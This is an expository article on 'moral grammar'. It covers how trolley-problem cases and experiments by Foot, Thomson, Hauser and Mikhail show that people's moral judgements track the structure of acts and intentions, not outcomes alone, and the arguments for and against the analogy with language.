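# Moral grammar, and how action and intention count in human moral judgement alongside outcomes

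## Judging acts that have the same outcome

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists use the term "moral grammar" for the largely unconscious rules and concepts by which a person classifies acts as permissible, forbidden or obligatory. They think people apply these rules to acts much as speakers apply a grammar to sentences, fluently and without being able to state them. Universal moral grammar is the further hypothesis that an innate capacity common to humans shapes the grammar each person acquires. Much of the evidence consists of people's reactions to short invented stories about life and death, two of which have received the most attention.

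In Bystander, a runaway trolley (tram) is heading for five workmen who cannot get clear in time. A passer-by can throw a switch to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. In Footbridge, the trolley is again heading for five workmen, but the passer-by is on a bridge over the track, next to a very heavy man. If she pushes him off, the trolley will kill him, and his body will stop it before it reaches the five.

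Most people think she is allowed to throw the switch, and most think she is not allowed to push the man. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) presented versions of both stories to website visitors. When only the story each person read first was counted, 89% said throwing the switch was permissible and 11% said pushing the man was.

In both stories, one person dies if she acts and five die if she does not, yet large majorities give opposite verdicts on the two acts. If people judged acts by net outcome alone, they would give both the same verdict. Bad counting cannot explain the difference, because the numbers are the same in both stories.

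### Where the cases come from

Before there were experiments on this puzzle, the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) illustrated it in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* by comparing the driver of a runaway tram with a judge. The driver can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, onto another, where there is one. The judge faces a mob that holds five hostages and wants a culprit for a crime. Nobody knows who did it, and the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both stories one person dies and five are saved, yet hardly anyone hesitates to say the driver should steer towards the one man, and most people are appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

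Foot also addressed two attempts to explain the difference by outcomes. The first is that framing a man corrupts the courts, which is itself a bad outcome. She replaced the judge with a private individual who kills an innocent man and passes him off as the criminal, and the act is still horrifying. The second is that the deaths are not equally certain. The man on the side track might find a foothold in the tunnel wall and live, whereas the judge needs his man dead and must find another way if the hanging fails. Foot granted that this matters in an uncertain world, but she pointed out that a result in medicine can be so certain that talk of probability is a quibble, and people still refuse to kill one person for spare parts that would save several. A sceptic can add that participants in an experiment may doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley. Hauser and colleagues told their participants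 to answer only from the information in the story, which helps, but nobody can check whether they did.

Foot's own explanation was that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever track he takes, so he should injure as few as he can. The judge would injure one man to help five.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, thought Foot's rule could not be right, and the cases now in use come from her attempts to show why. *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1976) named the problem and introduced Frank, a passenger who can turn the trolley after its driver has died of shock. A driver who stays on course kills five people, but if Frank does nothing, he only lets them die. If he turns the trolley, he therefore kills one person to save five. So does a transplant surgeon who cuts up a healthy man and gives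 his organs to five dying patients. Thomson held that Frank may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not operate, and Foot's rule cannot account for that difference. The same paper also describes George, who is standing on a footbridge beside a fat man.

In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) moved the passenger from the trolley to the side of the track, creating the Bystander case, and retold the footbridge story. According to *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, she eventually decided that she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution. By then, psychologists had begun using the stories.

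In Loop, also from 1985, the side track curves back and joins the main line. A trolley sent down it would come round and hit the five from the other end, except that the one man on the side track is heavy enough to stop it with his body. Thomson thought the passer-by may still turn the trolley, since an extra bit of track can hardly make a major moral difference. But the extra track makes the man's presence necessary for saving the five. If he vanished just before the passer-by acted, she could still save them in Bystander but not in Loop.

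In Drop Man, the last of the four, the heavy man is again on the footbridge, and a switch opens the floor beneath him so that he falls in front of the trolley. An online *Glossary* of moral psychology also lists this story as Footbridge, which is unfortunate because it may matter a good deal whether the agent touches the man. Thomson had described a similar case, in which a man leans on a low handrail and the agent can topple him by wobbling it, and she thought this no better than shoving him.

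In the order below, each story differs from the one before it in a single column.

| Case | Could she save the five if the man vanished first? | What does she move? | Does she touch the man? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Yes | The trolley | No |
| Loop | No | The trolley | No |
| Drop Man | No | The man | No |
| Footbridge | No | The man | Yes |

Bystander and Footbridge differ in every column, so the large gap between the verdicts on them cannot by itself show which difference people are responding to.

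### Outcome, act and state of mind

People who judge such a story may be responding to the outcome, the act, or the agent's state of mind. The outcome is who is dead, alive or hurt afterwards, and it is the same in all four stories.

An act consists of what the agent does, whom they do it to, and the chain of causes that leads to the harm. *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008) argues that humans have a moral faculty that judges by the causes of an action as well as its consequences. Thomson (1985) thought the trolley problem shows that we should not regard an act as "a solid nugget, without internal structure", though she found the view tempting. In her handrail example, wobbling the handrail wrongs nobody in itself, but it saves the five only if it topples the man. Thomson therefore counts the toppling among the agent's means, along with everything else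 the agent has to bring about for the plan to work. How to describe an act's structure is sometimes open to dispute. Hauser and colleagues mention one possible difference between the push and switch cases, which is that the push introduces a new threat while the switch redirects an existing one. Thomson thinks both agents redirect the same threat, since in each case a trolley that was going to hit five people comes to threaten one.

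The agent's state of mind covers what she believes, wants and plans. *Moral Judgment and Deontology* (May 2014) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Liane Young and her collaborators varied it independently of the outcome. In the story, Grace puts a white powder in her friend's coffee. Its four versions vary whether she believes the powder is sugar or poison, and whether it really is sugar or poison. The friend dies in the two versions where it is poison. Participants mostly thought Grace's act was wrong when she believed the powder was poison, even if it was sugar and her friend was unharmed. When she believed it was sugar, they mostly thought the act was permissible, even if her friend died.

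The trolley stories separate the outcome from everything else, but they do not separate the act from the state of mind. In every version, the passer-by wants to save the five and knows that one man will die. The versions differ in whether hitting him is part of her plan. Foot distinguishes "direct" from "oblique" intention. A person directly intends her ends and the means to them, and obliquely intends whatever she foresees but does not need. Under the principle of double effect, which Foot took from Catholic discussions of abortion, a person may sometimes bring about obliquely what she may not directly intend. When a man's body stops a trolley, it is both a link in the causal chain and something the agent intends to use, so people who judge that pushing him is wrong could be responding to either.

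It is also hard to say where the intended part of a plan ends. Foot imagined potholers trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the mouth of a cave. They blow him up with dynamite, then argue that they intended only to blow him into small pieces and that his death was a side effect. Nobody would accept this argument, but Foot admitted that defenders of double effect would struggle to say exactly where to draw the line.

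### What researchers ask

Researchers also ask different questions in different studies, and the answers do not always vary together. Hauser and colleagues asked people to say yes or no to whether it was morally permissible to act. A "yes" could reflect either of two opinions that Thomson distinguished. Some of the people she consulted said that a driver may turn the trolley, and others said that he must.

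Other researchers ask how wrong an act is. In a 2006 study, Cushman, Young and Hauser gave each participant 32 scenarios and had them rate the harmful act, or the harmful failure to act, on a scale. A scale shows differences that a yes-or-no answer would hide. But as May points out, a small difference on a scale may reveal little about the line between right and wrong, because people can rate two acts differently and still think both are forbidden.

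Thomson argued that, even in principle, ranking acts from bad to worse does not settle which of them an agent may perform. Killing five is worse than killing one, other things being equal. Suppose the transplant surgeon poisoned his five patients himself, because he stood to inherit from them, and has since repented. If he leaves them to die, he will have murdered five people for money. If he cuts up the healthy man, he will have killed one person in a misguided attempt to save five. Murdering the five is plainly worse, but he still may not operate.

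Questions about blame concern the person rather than the act. In Foot's example, merchants sell cooking oil for money, knowing it is poisonous, and unemployed gravediggers sell the same oil because they want graves to dig. Only the gravediggers intend the deaths, yet Foot saw no reason why a believer in double effect should think the merchants any less wicked. The doctrine is about when a harmful act is permissible, and earning a living makes neither sale permissible.

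Outcomes seem to matter more when people judge punishment than when they judge wrongness. May reports 2008 experiments by the psychologist Fiery Cushman in which the agent's intentions influenced judgements of wrongness more than judgements of blame and punishment, which depended comparatively more on outcomes. An experimenter who asked only about punishment, and presented the answers as findings about right and wrong, would exaggerate how much importance people attach to outcomes.

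Some accounts of this research also bring in the question of what people would do. Barrett (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Morality*, describes trolley studies as asking participants whether they would kill one person to save several. Hauser and colleagues state that they studied judgement, not behaviour. A person may well think it permissible to throw the switch while doubting that she could do it.

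### How people judge and how they should

According to consequentialist theories, an act is right or wrong solely because of its effects. Under act utilitarianism, the standard example, the right act is the one that maximises happiness.

Deontological theories explain why an act is right or wrong by appealing to duties or principles that generally do not reduce to producing the best effects. One example is Kant's principle against treating a person merely as a means.

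A deontologist can take outcomes into account. Barrett summarises deontology as the view that the moral character of an act depends on duties and rules "and not the outcomes", but this fits Foot and Thomson badly, since both think it matters that fewer people die when the driver turns. A single verdict also doesn't make a person a deontologist. The psychologist Joshua Greene calls a judgement "characteristically deontological" if it favours the kind of conclusion deontologists tend to reach, for instance that an act is wrong despite its benefits. The *Glossary* also quotes Bertram Gawronski and colleagues, who hold that nobody can classify a judgement as deontological without first confirming that it is sensitive to moral norms. They seem to be right, because someone who rejects every proposal in every dilemma out of a general dislike of intervening will agree with Kant about the footbridge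 without following any of his principles.

Both families of theory address the normative question of what makes an act right. The contrast between Bystander and Footbridge is evidence only on the descriptive question of how people judge. It is evidence against the hypothesis that ordinary people judge as consequentialists, but it does not refute consequentialism, because its defenders can reply that the majority is mistaken about the footbridge. Likewise, finding that most people follow the principle of double effect would not show that the principle is true.

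The two questions are easy to confuse because philosophers and psychologists work with the same stories. Foot and Thomson wanted to know what an agent may do, and they treated agreement about cases as something a theory has to explain. Thomson reports that "everybody to whom I have put this case" says the shove from the footbridge is not permissible. May notes that many philosophers still evaluate moral theories partly by how well they capture such reactions, so the structure of common-sense morality, which is partly an empirical matter, is relevant to their arguments. Philosophers disagree about whether these reactions deserve that authority. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes philosophers who deny that psychology has any bearing on ethics, and others who expect it to change the best moral theories.

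Psychologists use these stories as experimental tools. Hauser and colleagues compare them to the black and white gratings that vision scientists show their subjects, because no participant has a personal attachment to the heavy man and an experimenter can change one feature of the story at a time. They concede that the method explores only a fragment of moral psychology.

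## The argument that people follow moral rules they cannot state

Many people who give opposite verdicts on Bystander and Footbridge cannot say why. Defenders of moral grammar compare them to native speakers of a language. An English speaker accepts "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" and rejects "Frank is more foolish than Joe's", but she probably cannot state the contraction rule that the second breaks, and nobody taught it to her. The example comes from the 2006 draft of *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy*, by Hauser, Young and Cushman.

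### Rawls's remark and what others made of it

The political philosopher John Rawls compared the sense of justice to the sense of grammar in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Native speakers can tell which sentences are well formed. To describe that ability, a linguist has to find principles that sort sentences as the speakers do, and these go far beyond the rules taught at school. He thought that everyday maxims would probably not describe the sense of justice adequately either, and that a correct account would need theoretical constructions that ordinary people never mention. Martin (2012) recounts in *Against the Linguistic Analogy* that Rawls also noticed that adults are ready to make a "potentially infinite number and variety" of moral judgements, although their experience of human action is limited.

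Rawls's book is mainly about just institutions, and other people turned the remark into a research programme. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, who defended a version of the comparison in 1977, later pointed out that nobody teaches ordinary people the principle of double effect. The philosopher Susan Dwyer observed that people find their judgements of acts as hard to explain as their judgements of sentences. *The Linguistic Analogy* (Dwyer, Huebner and Hauser, 2010) describes the hope that careful attention to everyday moral judgements will reveal a small set of implicit rules behind them.

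John Mikhail, a legal scholar, wrote his doctoral thesis on Rawls's comparison and developed it into a formal theory whose main rules come from law. Marc Hauser, a psychologist and biologist, collected large-scale data and added claims about evolution. In his Tanner Lectures, Hauser (2008) proposed that biology supplies options from which each culture selects, and that this selection determines both whether a society speaks Korean or French and which killings it punishes. The legal theorist Mahlmann (2023) argues in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law* that the principles behind moral judgement also help to justify equal human rights.

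### Five questions borrowed from linguistics

Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, organised the programme around five questions, each of which has a direct parallel in Chomsky's linguistics.

| About language | About morality |
|---|---|
| What constitutes knowledge of a language? | What constitutes moral knowledge? |
| How do children acquire it? | How do children acquire it? |
| How do people use it to speak and understand? | How do people use it to act and to judge acts? |
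| How does the brain realise it? | How does the brain realise it? |
| How did it evolve? | How did it evolve? |

Most of the work so far addresses the top row, the contents of an adult's moral grammar. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2011), in *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, think this is the right place to start, because explaining how children acquire a moral grammar, or how it evolved, requires first knowing what those contents are.

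A theory that correctly answers the question in the top row is "descriptively adequate". Demont (2013), in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, explains that even an accurate list of people's verdicts would not qualify. The theory must consist of principles that generate a verdict for every possible case and assign a structure to it. A theory is "explanatorily adequate" if it also describes the moral sense a child starts with and shows how the adult's develops from it. Mikhail has a separate requirement of normative adequacy because a theory could pass both tests without showing that its principles are good ones.

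Another borrowed distinction is between competence, which is what a person knows, and performance, which is what she does with that knowledge on a given occasion. A drunk speaker may garble her sentences without having forgotten any English. Mahlmann's example is that loud techno music makes people worse at mathematics, but nobody would study techno to learn how the mind does mathematics. He thinks self-interest and passion similarly disturb moral judgement, so he wants theorists to work from what Rawls called considered judgements, which people make dispassionately and with the correct facts.

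This is reasonable, but it lets theorists dismiss data that don't fit their theory. Demont objects that the psychologists who build the theory also decide which judgements reveal competence. If they keep only the judgements that fit, the theory's predictions come true trivially. The obvious remedy is to exclude people by a test unrelated to the prediction, as Hauser and colleagues did in their 2007 study. They dropped the 2.7% of participants who approved of a needless death in a control story, and six people who answered within four seconds, too little time to read and understand the text.

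### The argument for moral grammar

Mikhail's central argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can judge indefinitely many acts that they have never come across before.
2. Their judgements are quick and stable, and they follow a pattern.
3. The story alone does not contain the pattern.
4. So the mind must supply rules and concepts, with which it builds a representation of the act and classifies it.

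Martin classes this as an inference to the best explanation. It is therefore only as strong as the competing explanations are weak.

The first premise, that people can judge new cases, rules out the idea that they have memorised a list of verdicts. Chomsky made the same point about language with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which speakers recognise as grammatical even though it is meaningless and was new when he wrote it. But a person could also judge new cases by comparing them with remembered ones, or by noticing how much they alarm her, and neither method requires a grammar.

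The second premise holds better for some cases than for others. Hauser and colleagues found the gap between Bystander and Footbridge in all 36 demographic groups they could test, defined by traits such as age, religion and education. People's judgements are much less consistent for pairs of stories that differ only in whether a death is a means to an end.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. A trolley story describes where everyone is standing and what the switch does, but not which death is a means and which is a side effect. In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998) drew a parallel with sentences, arguing that permissibility depends on how a person mentally represents an act, not on the surface features of its description. They drew these representations as diagrams called act trees. The reader's mind has to work out what is a means to what,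 which is hard to deny, but this doesn't establish that it then applies a rule.

### Operative and expressed principles

Mikhail and colleagues argue that people follow moral rules they cannot state. They distinguish a person's operative principles, which produce her judgements, from the principles she expresses when she tries to justify them. Lawrence Kohlberg, who dominated the study of moral development before their work, relied on expressed principles. On his scale, people reach the highest stage when they can justify their decisions by Kant's principle against treating people merely as means, so someone who judges soundly but explains her judgements poorly would score badly.

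In their small 1998 study, Mikhail and colleagues ran three experiments with 125 men and women aged 18 to 60, who judged whether various acts were permissible. The participants largely agreed with one another and with the predictions of the act trees, but they cited widely different principles and were consistently unable to state the ones that would explain their judgements. Many seemed puzzled by how strong their intuitions were and by how a small change of wording could shift them. These results are suggestive, but the published paper is a one-page abstract that gives no percentages, so readers cannot tell how much agreement there was.

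About 5,000 people visited Hauser and colleagues' website between September 2003 and January 2004 and judged at least one of four trolley stories. The visitors came from 120 countries, although most were English-speaking and a large majority were American. Two of the stories were versions of Bystander and Footbridge. In the other two, a man throws a switch to send a train onto a side track, where a heavy object will slow it down and give five people time to escape. In Ned's story, which resembles Loop, the heavy object is another man. In Oscar's, another man happens to be standing in front of the object. Ned and Oscar both kill one person to save five, but only Ned needs the person to be there. Counting only the first story each person read, 56% said Ned's act was permissible and 72% said Oscar's was.

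The researchers then asked people who had judged two stories differently to explain why. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the stories, even the agent's sex, and claimed that the difference mattered. They coded answers from 597 people who had accepted the switch in Bystander and rejected the push in Footbridge. After they discarded 267 answers, 30% of the rest were sufficient. People who gave insufficient answers typically said "it was a gut feeling" or appealed to the numbers in one story and to the wrongness of killing in the other.

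Only 5.8% of people who saw both the Ned and Oscar stories in one session judged them differently, presumably because the texts look so alike. The researchers therefore wrote to people who had judged only one of the stories, and 207 of them judged the other an average of 20 weeks later. Of these, 68 accepted Oscar's act and rejected Ned's. Only 23 of their explanations remained after coding, and three of those were sufficient.

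These percentages depend heavily on the decision to discard some answers. Some of the discarded answers were blank. Others added assumptions to the story, such as that a man's body cannot stop a train, or that people who wander along railway tracks are reckless. Hauser and colleagues think people invent such assumptions because they cannot otherwise account for their verdicts. That may be right, but a participant who really doubted that a body would stop a train had a good reason to treat Footbridge differently. If all 267 discarded answers had been sufficient, the share for Bystander and Footbridge would have been about 61%, and if none had been, about 17%. The true figure is probably well below the upper limit.

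People who had read some moral philosophy gave a sufficient explanation more often than others (41% against 27%), but their verdicts on Bystander and Footbridge were nearly identical to everyone else's. We would expect this if reading philosophy helps people describe a distinction they were already making.

However, people can state some of the distinctions that guide their moral judgements. In the 2006 experiments, according to Hauser, Young and Cushman, 80% of participants could identify the difference between action and omission behind their judgements, but only 30% could identify the difference between intended and foreseen harm. The case for tacit rules is therefore strongest for the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect.

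### The case against the comparison

In a 2007 critique of the programme, the psychologist Emmanuel Dupoux and the philosopher Pierre Jacob doubted that a formal grammar is a good model of moral capacities. Dwyer and Hauser accused them, in the title of a 2008 reply, of throwing out the baby, the bathwater and the bathtub. The dispute is mostly about whether morality has anything like syntax, whether moral verdicts are as categorical as grammatical ones, and how far explicit reasoning can change moral verdicts.

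Syntax combines words into phrases and phrases into sentences, largely without regard to their meaning. Act trees are also hierarchical, but people have to work out means and ends to understand any behaviour, even making tea. The structure in an act tree may therefore belong to the general understanding of action, which moral judgement merely draws on.

Hauser, Young and Cushman accept a good deal of this in their reply to two other critics, the philosophers Jesse Prinz and Ron Mallon. They say that the systems that represent actions, intentions, causes and outcomes are not specific to morality, and that language also draws on general systems. Babies less than 48 hours old showed no preference for human speech over the calls of rhesus monkeys, which suggests that early speech perception relies on general hearing. They claim that only the principles that combine these representations into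 a verdict are specifically moral. This position is consistent, but it gives moral syntax a very small role. A single rule against harming someone as a means, applied to a richly structured description of the act, would be enough to distinguish Ned's case from Oscar's.

Some of the programme's own data support critics who doubt that moral verdicts are categorical. Almost every English speaker rejects "Him loves her", whereas 56% of participants accepted Ned's use of a man to stop a train. If these people have a rule against such acts, most of them set it aside. Grammar has grey areas too, since some sentences strike speakers as odd rather than plainly wrong. A more serious difficulty is that Hauser, Young and Cushman state their principles as comparisons, for example that harm as a means is morally worse than equivalent harm as a side effect. As Thomson argued, ranking acts does not settle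 which are permissible.

Morality seems to differ most from grammar in the role of reasoning. A linguist can explain the contraction rule to a speaker, and "than Joe's" will sound as wrong as before. But someone who discovers what causes her reaction to the footbridge case may conclude that the reaction is a mistake. Rawls had already remarked, in the same section 9, that people may want to revise their considered judgements once they see the principles behind them, even if the principles fit the judgements perfectly, whereas an astronomer who dislikes the motions of the planets cannot alter them. Dupoux similarly holds in *Le langage et son acquisition* (2008) that moral intuitions are partly automatic and closed to introspection, but interact with beliefs that have a social basis.

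A defender can answer that reasoning changes people's conclusions but not their underlying intuitions. People with and without philosophical training gave nearly identical verdicts on Bystander and Footbridge, which fits that answer. The verdicts on Ned and Oscar fit it less well. Among people with some exposure to moral philosophy, 53% accepted Ned's act and 78% accepted Oscar's, a gap of 25 percentage points. Among the rest, the gap was 13 points (57% and 70%). Hauser and colleagues found no effect of training among people who had judged both stories, but hardly anyone in that group distinguished the two. Reading about double effect may teach people to apply it, or people who already care about such distinctions may be more likely to take a philosophy course.

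Mahlmann's later defence of what he calls the mentalist approach relies on the distinction between competence and performance. He complains that in much recent moral psychology, researchers study influences that skew performance, such as smells, and present the results as findings about moral competence. He also prefers artificial cases to politically charged ones, and considers opinions about abortion useless as evidence about the moral faculty. He expects to find principles of equal treatment, altruism and respect for persons, including a ban on using people merely as means.

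For Mahlmann, "universal moral grammar" is only a metaphor for the search for such principles, so the lack of a moral syntax is not a problem for his view. His evidence for the ban on using people is less convincing. He infers the ban from reactions to Footbridge, which also involves a shove, and when Hauser and colleagues removed the shove, a majority accepted using the man. He could call the majority's answer a performance error, but without an independent reason for doing so, he would face Demont's objection.

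Mallon, a more generous critic than most, agreed in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out* that the comparison with language can be an important guide to research even if it turns out to be weak. The Ned and Oscar stories are a good example, because a researcher has little reason to write them unless she suspects that the structure of a plan matters.

### Structured processing and a moral faculty

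The Ned and Oscar cases provide the best evidence in the 2007 study that unconscious moral processing is structured. If people reacted only to deaths, or only to physical contact, they would judge the two cases alike. The 16-point difference is modest, but it shows that some people respond to the role the victim plays in the plan. Participants' failure to explain their judgments suggests that most of these people do not know they are doing so.

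On their own, the failed explanations would be much weaker evidence that people follow moral rules they cannot state. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi system moral psychology*, cite people's inability to justify their convictions as a main reason to think that moral judgement is intuitive in general. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt found the same inability when he asked people about disgusting but harmless acts, and concluded that emotion produces the verdicts. Hauser and colleagues see their own view as compatible with a role for emotion. They argue only that something must first analyse the causes and intentions.

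A rule can fit people's verdicts without being a rule that people use. The 2006 draft compares moral knowledge to that of a baseball player who runs to the right spot to catch a ball but can't state the mathematics of its flight. The example can also count against the programme, because on one account fielders run so that the ball stays at a steady angle in their view, which requires no calculation of its path. If so, an equation could predict exactly where a fielder will end up and still be wrong about what is going on in his head. Hauser, Young and Cushman agree with Mallon that fitting the verdicts is only a first step towards finding the principles in people's heads.

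The three researchers also admit that they do not know whether the principles they have tested belong to a moral faculty or to the general systems that supply it with information. If they belong to the general systems, they should also affect non-moral judgements, and the researchers recommend looking for such effects. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* (2025) still treats it as a central open question whether children acquire morality through a specifically moral mechanism, and calls for more theoretical work before anyone extends moral grammar from harm to fairness.

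The claim that the faculty is innate needs a separate argument, which starts from how little evidence children have. Martin points out that morality might be innate without resembling language at all, so showing that it is innate would not show that people have a moral grammar. Mikhail wrote in 2007 that none of the evidence was conclusive, but that together it gave "at least modest support" to the hypothesis of an innate moral faculty analogous in some respects to the faculty of language.

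## How the moral grammar model turns a story into a verdict

Mikhail's model treats ordinary people as intuitive lawyers. A court that tries somebody for battery needs a rule that defines the offence, and it needs to know who touched whom, for what purpose, and whether the other person agreed. Mikhail thinks that people who read a trolley story need the same information, and that they work it out unconsciously before they reach a verdict. His model therefore has deontic rules, which give an act its status, and structural descriptions, which represent the act in terms the rules can use. Conversion rules derive the description from the words of the story. *Universal moral grammar* contains a short version of the model, and *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence* (Mikhail, 2011) sets it out in full.

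### The deontic rules

The model only has to list the acts that are forbidden, because an act is permissible if it is not forbidden, and obligatory if failing to do it is forbidden. By default, people may do anything that no rule forbids, which Mikhail calls the principle of natural liberty.

The most important prohibition in the trolley cases is the one on intentional battery, which is harmful or offensive contact with a person who has not consented to it. The agent need not use his hands, so sending a train into a man is a battery, just as punching him is. In law, an agent intends the contact if he is practically certain it will follow, even if he would rather it didn't. Turning the trolley in Bystander is therefore also a battery, and a model with only this prohibition would forbid an act that most people accept.

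The principle of double effect provides the exception. In Mikhail's version, an otherwise forbidden act that has both good and bad effects may be permissible if it meets four conditions:

1. The agent does not directly intend the forbidden act itself.
2. The agent directly intends the good effects but not the bad ones.
3. The good effects outweigh the bad ones.
4. There is no morally better alternative.

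The principle can excuse an act but cannot forbid one by itself. It is narrower than the legal defence of necessity, which can excuse a person who deliberately chooses the lesser of two evils.

The rescue principle, which covers failures to act, forbids a person from letting somebody die if she could prevent the death without endangering herself or breaking a more basic rule. If the side track were empty, this principle would require the passer-by to throw the switch. With a man on the side track, throwing the switch involves a battery, so the rescue principle no longer requires it. The principle of double effect still allows it, so the passer-by may either throw the switch or leave it alone.

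The full model also has a rule about self-preservation and a "moral calculus of risk" based on the work of Henry Terry, an American legal scholar. In Terry's test, whether a risk is reasonable depends on how likely the harm is, how much the endangered thing is worth, how valuable the agent's goal is, how likely the conduct is to achieve it, and whether the agent could have achieved it without the risk. Trolley stories stipulate what will happen, so the risk calculus has little effect on verdicts about them.

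### Act trees

The rules apply to acts, but the same behaviour can be described as several different acts. Hank, the agent in Mikhail's version of Bystander, throws a switch, turns a train and kills a man. These descriptions have an order, because Hank turns the train by throwing the switch and not the other way round.

Mikhail took his account of this order from the American philosopher Alvin Goldman, who called the relation "level-generation" in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). Throwing the switch generates turning the train, and turning the train generates killing the man. The relation runs in one direction only, and no act generates itself. It also holds across the whole chain, so throwing the switch generates killing the man. Goldman counted these as three separate acts, whereas other philosophers count one act with three descriptions, but the diagrams work equally well on either view.

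In an act tree, the main line runs from the most basic thing the agent does, at the bottom, through his means to his end at the top. Side effects are on branches. Mikhail distinguishes what an agent knowingly generates (K-generation) from what he intentionally generates, as a means or an end (I-generation). Hank knowingly generates everything in his tree, including the man's death, but he intentionally generates only what is on the main line.

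Two kinds of sentence can show whether a tree matches the way people understand the act:

- "By" should connect a higher description to a lower one. "Hank killed the man by turning the train" sounds right, and "Hank turned the train by killing the man" sounds wrong.
- "In order to" should connect a lower description to a higher one, but only along the main line. "Hank threw the switch in order to turn the train" is fine. "Hank threw the switch in order to kill the man" is not, because the death is on a branch.

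The "by" sentences test the causal order, and the "in order to" sentences test what the agent was trying to do. Neither requires a moral opinion.

### From the words to the tree

The conversion rules supply the labels that the story leaves out, such as "battery", "means" and "side effect", in five steps.

The reader starts with the temporal structure, sorting the events by when they happen instead of when the story mentions them. In Hank's case, the order is that he throws the switch, the train turns, it hits the man, and the man dies.

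To find the causal structure, the person judging the story breaks verbs down into causes and effects. "Kill" becomes "cause to die", and "turn the train" becomes "cause the train to turn". She can then link the events into chains that begin with something the agent does.

The moral structure comes from three rewrite rules, each of which replaces a neutral label with a moral one. The first labels a person's death a bad effect, the second labels preventing a bad effect good, and the third labels preventing a good effect bad. The last two can apply repeatedly, so the rules can cover any number of new situations. For example, if a guard grabs Hank's arm to stop him saving the five, the guard does something bad by preventing a good effect, and anyone who stops the guard does something good by preventing a bad one.

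The reader also needs the intentional structure, which the causes alone cannot determine. Hank saves five people and kills one by throwing the switch, and the same chain of events would occur if he hated the man on the side track and cared nothing for the five. Mikhail proposes that the reader assumes the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Saving the five is then the end, whatever leads from the basic act to that end is a means, and everything else is a side effect.

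The last step produces the deontic structure. The reader looks for contacts with a person, asks whether that person consented, and marks each battery at the right place in the tree. She marks any homicide in the same way. Since the stories do not mention consent, she needs another default assumption, that a man would not agree to be hit by a train.

These steps need not correspond to a sequence of events in the brain. Mikhail follows the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system has to compute from the procedure it uses and the hardware it runs on. *Universal moral grammar* concentrates on the first. Its model can be right about what information people must extract from a story even if they extract it in a different order, or all at once.

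### Bystander and Footbridge side by side

Mikhail's lecture slides *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (University of Pennsylvania Law School, 2017) show the finished trees for Hank and for Ian, who throws the man in Footbridge. In the table below, the main line runs upwards from the basic act to the agent's end. t(0) is the moment of the throw, and m, n, o and p are intervals of unstated length.

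| Place in the tree | Hank (Bystander) | Ian (Footbridge) |
|---|---|---|
| End | Prevents the train from killing the five, t(+n) | Prevents the train from killing the five, t(+n+o) |
| Means | Turns the train, t(+n) | Causes the train to hit the man, t(+n): **battery** |
| Means | Throws the switch, t(0) | Throws the man, t(0): **battery** |
| Means | | Touches the man, t(−m): **battery** |
| Side effects | Causes the train to hit the man, t(+n+o): **battery**; homicide, t(+n+o+p) | Homicide, t(+n+p) |

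Hank's main line is short. He throws the switch, which turns the train, and the five are safe as soon as it turns. At that point a branch leaves the main line, on which the train hits the man, which is a battery, and kills him, which is a homicide. The battery and the homicide come after the rescue and contribute nothing to it.

The prohibition of battery applies to Hank's act, so the reader has to check the four conditions of double effect. Hank does not directly intend the battery, and by default he intends the rescue, not the death. Five lives outweigh one, and he has no better option in the story. All four conditions are met, so his act is permissible.

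Ian has to touch the man, throw him, and have the train hit him before the five are safe. Each of these is a battery, and all three are on the main line. His act fails the first condition, so double effect doesn't excuse it and it remains prohibited. He saves the same number of people, but this makes no difference because an act has to meet all four conditions.

In Ian's tree, the homicide is on a branch because his plan requires the collision but not the man's death. The model therefore classes Ian's act as wrong because he uses battery as a means, while the killing is a side effect, as it is for Hank.

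The same slides report an experiment with 40 people in which the verdicts on the two cases differed as sharply as predicted by the derivations. One participant wrote, "It's amazing that I would not throw a person but would throw a switch".

### Six cases and a yes-or-no rule

Mikhail also collected verdicts on four cases that fall between these two. Three appeared earlier. Oscar's is the story with a man standing in front of a heavy object, Ned's is Loop, and Victor's is Drop Man. In the fourth, Walter can throw a switch that collapses a footbridge into the path of the train. The wreckage will stop the train, but a man is standing on the bridge. The percentages come from *Universal moral grammar*.

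| Agent | What stops the train reaching the five | Batteries | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hank | The turn onto the side track | Side effect | 90% |
| Walter | The collapsed bridge | Side effect | 68% |
| Oscar | A heavy object behind the man | Side effect | 62% |
| Ned | The man on the loop | One as a means | 48% |
| Victor | The man, dropped by a switch | Two as means | 37% |
| Ian | The man, thrown by hand | Three as means | 10% |

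Mikhail explains the order by the number of batteries and their place in the tree. A majority accepts the act when battery is only a side effect but rejects it when battery is a means, and the majority against it grows with the number of batteries. Victor commits one fewer battery than Ian because he drops the man without touching him, and in Ned's case the only battery is the collision. Mikhail calls the data preliminary, but the 14-point gap between Oscar and Ned is close to what Hauser and colleagues found with a much larger sample.

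The order of the acceptance rates fits the model better than the percentages do. Under the rules, each of these acts is either permissible or forbidden, and one battery as a means is enough to make an act forbidden. If everybody applied the same rules to the same tree, the acceptance rates for Hank, Walter and Oscar would all be close to 100%, and the others would be close to zero. Ned's 48% is closer to an even split. A narrow majority accepted his act in Hauser and colleagues' study, so even the majority verdict on it is uncertain.

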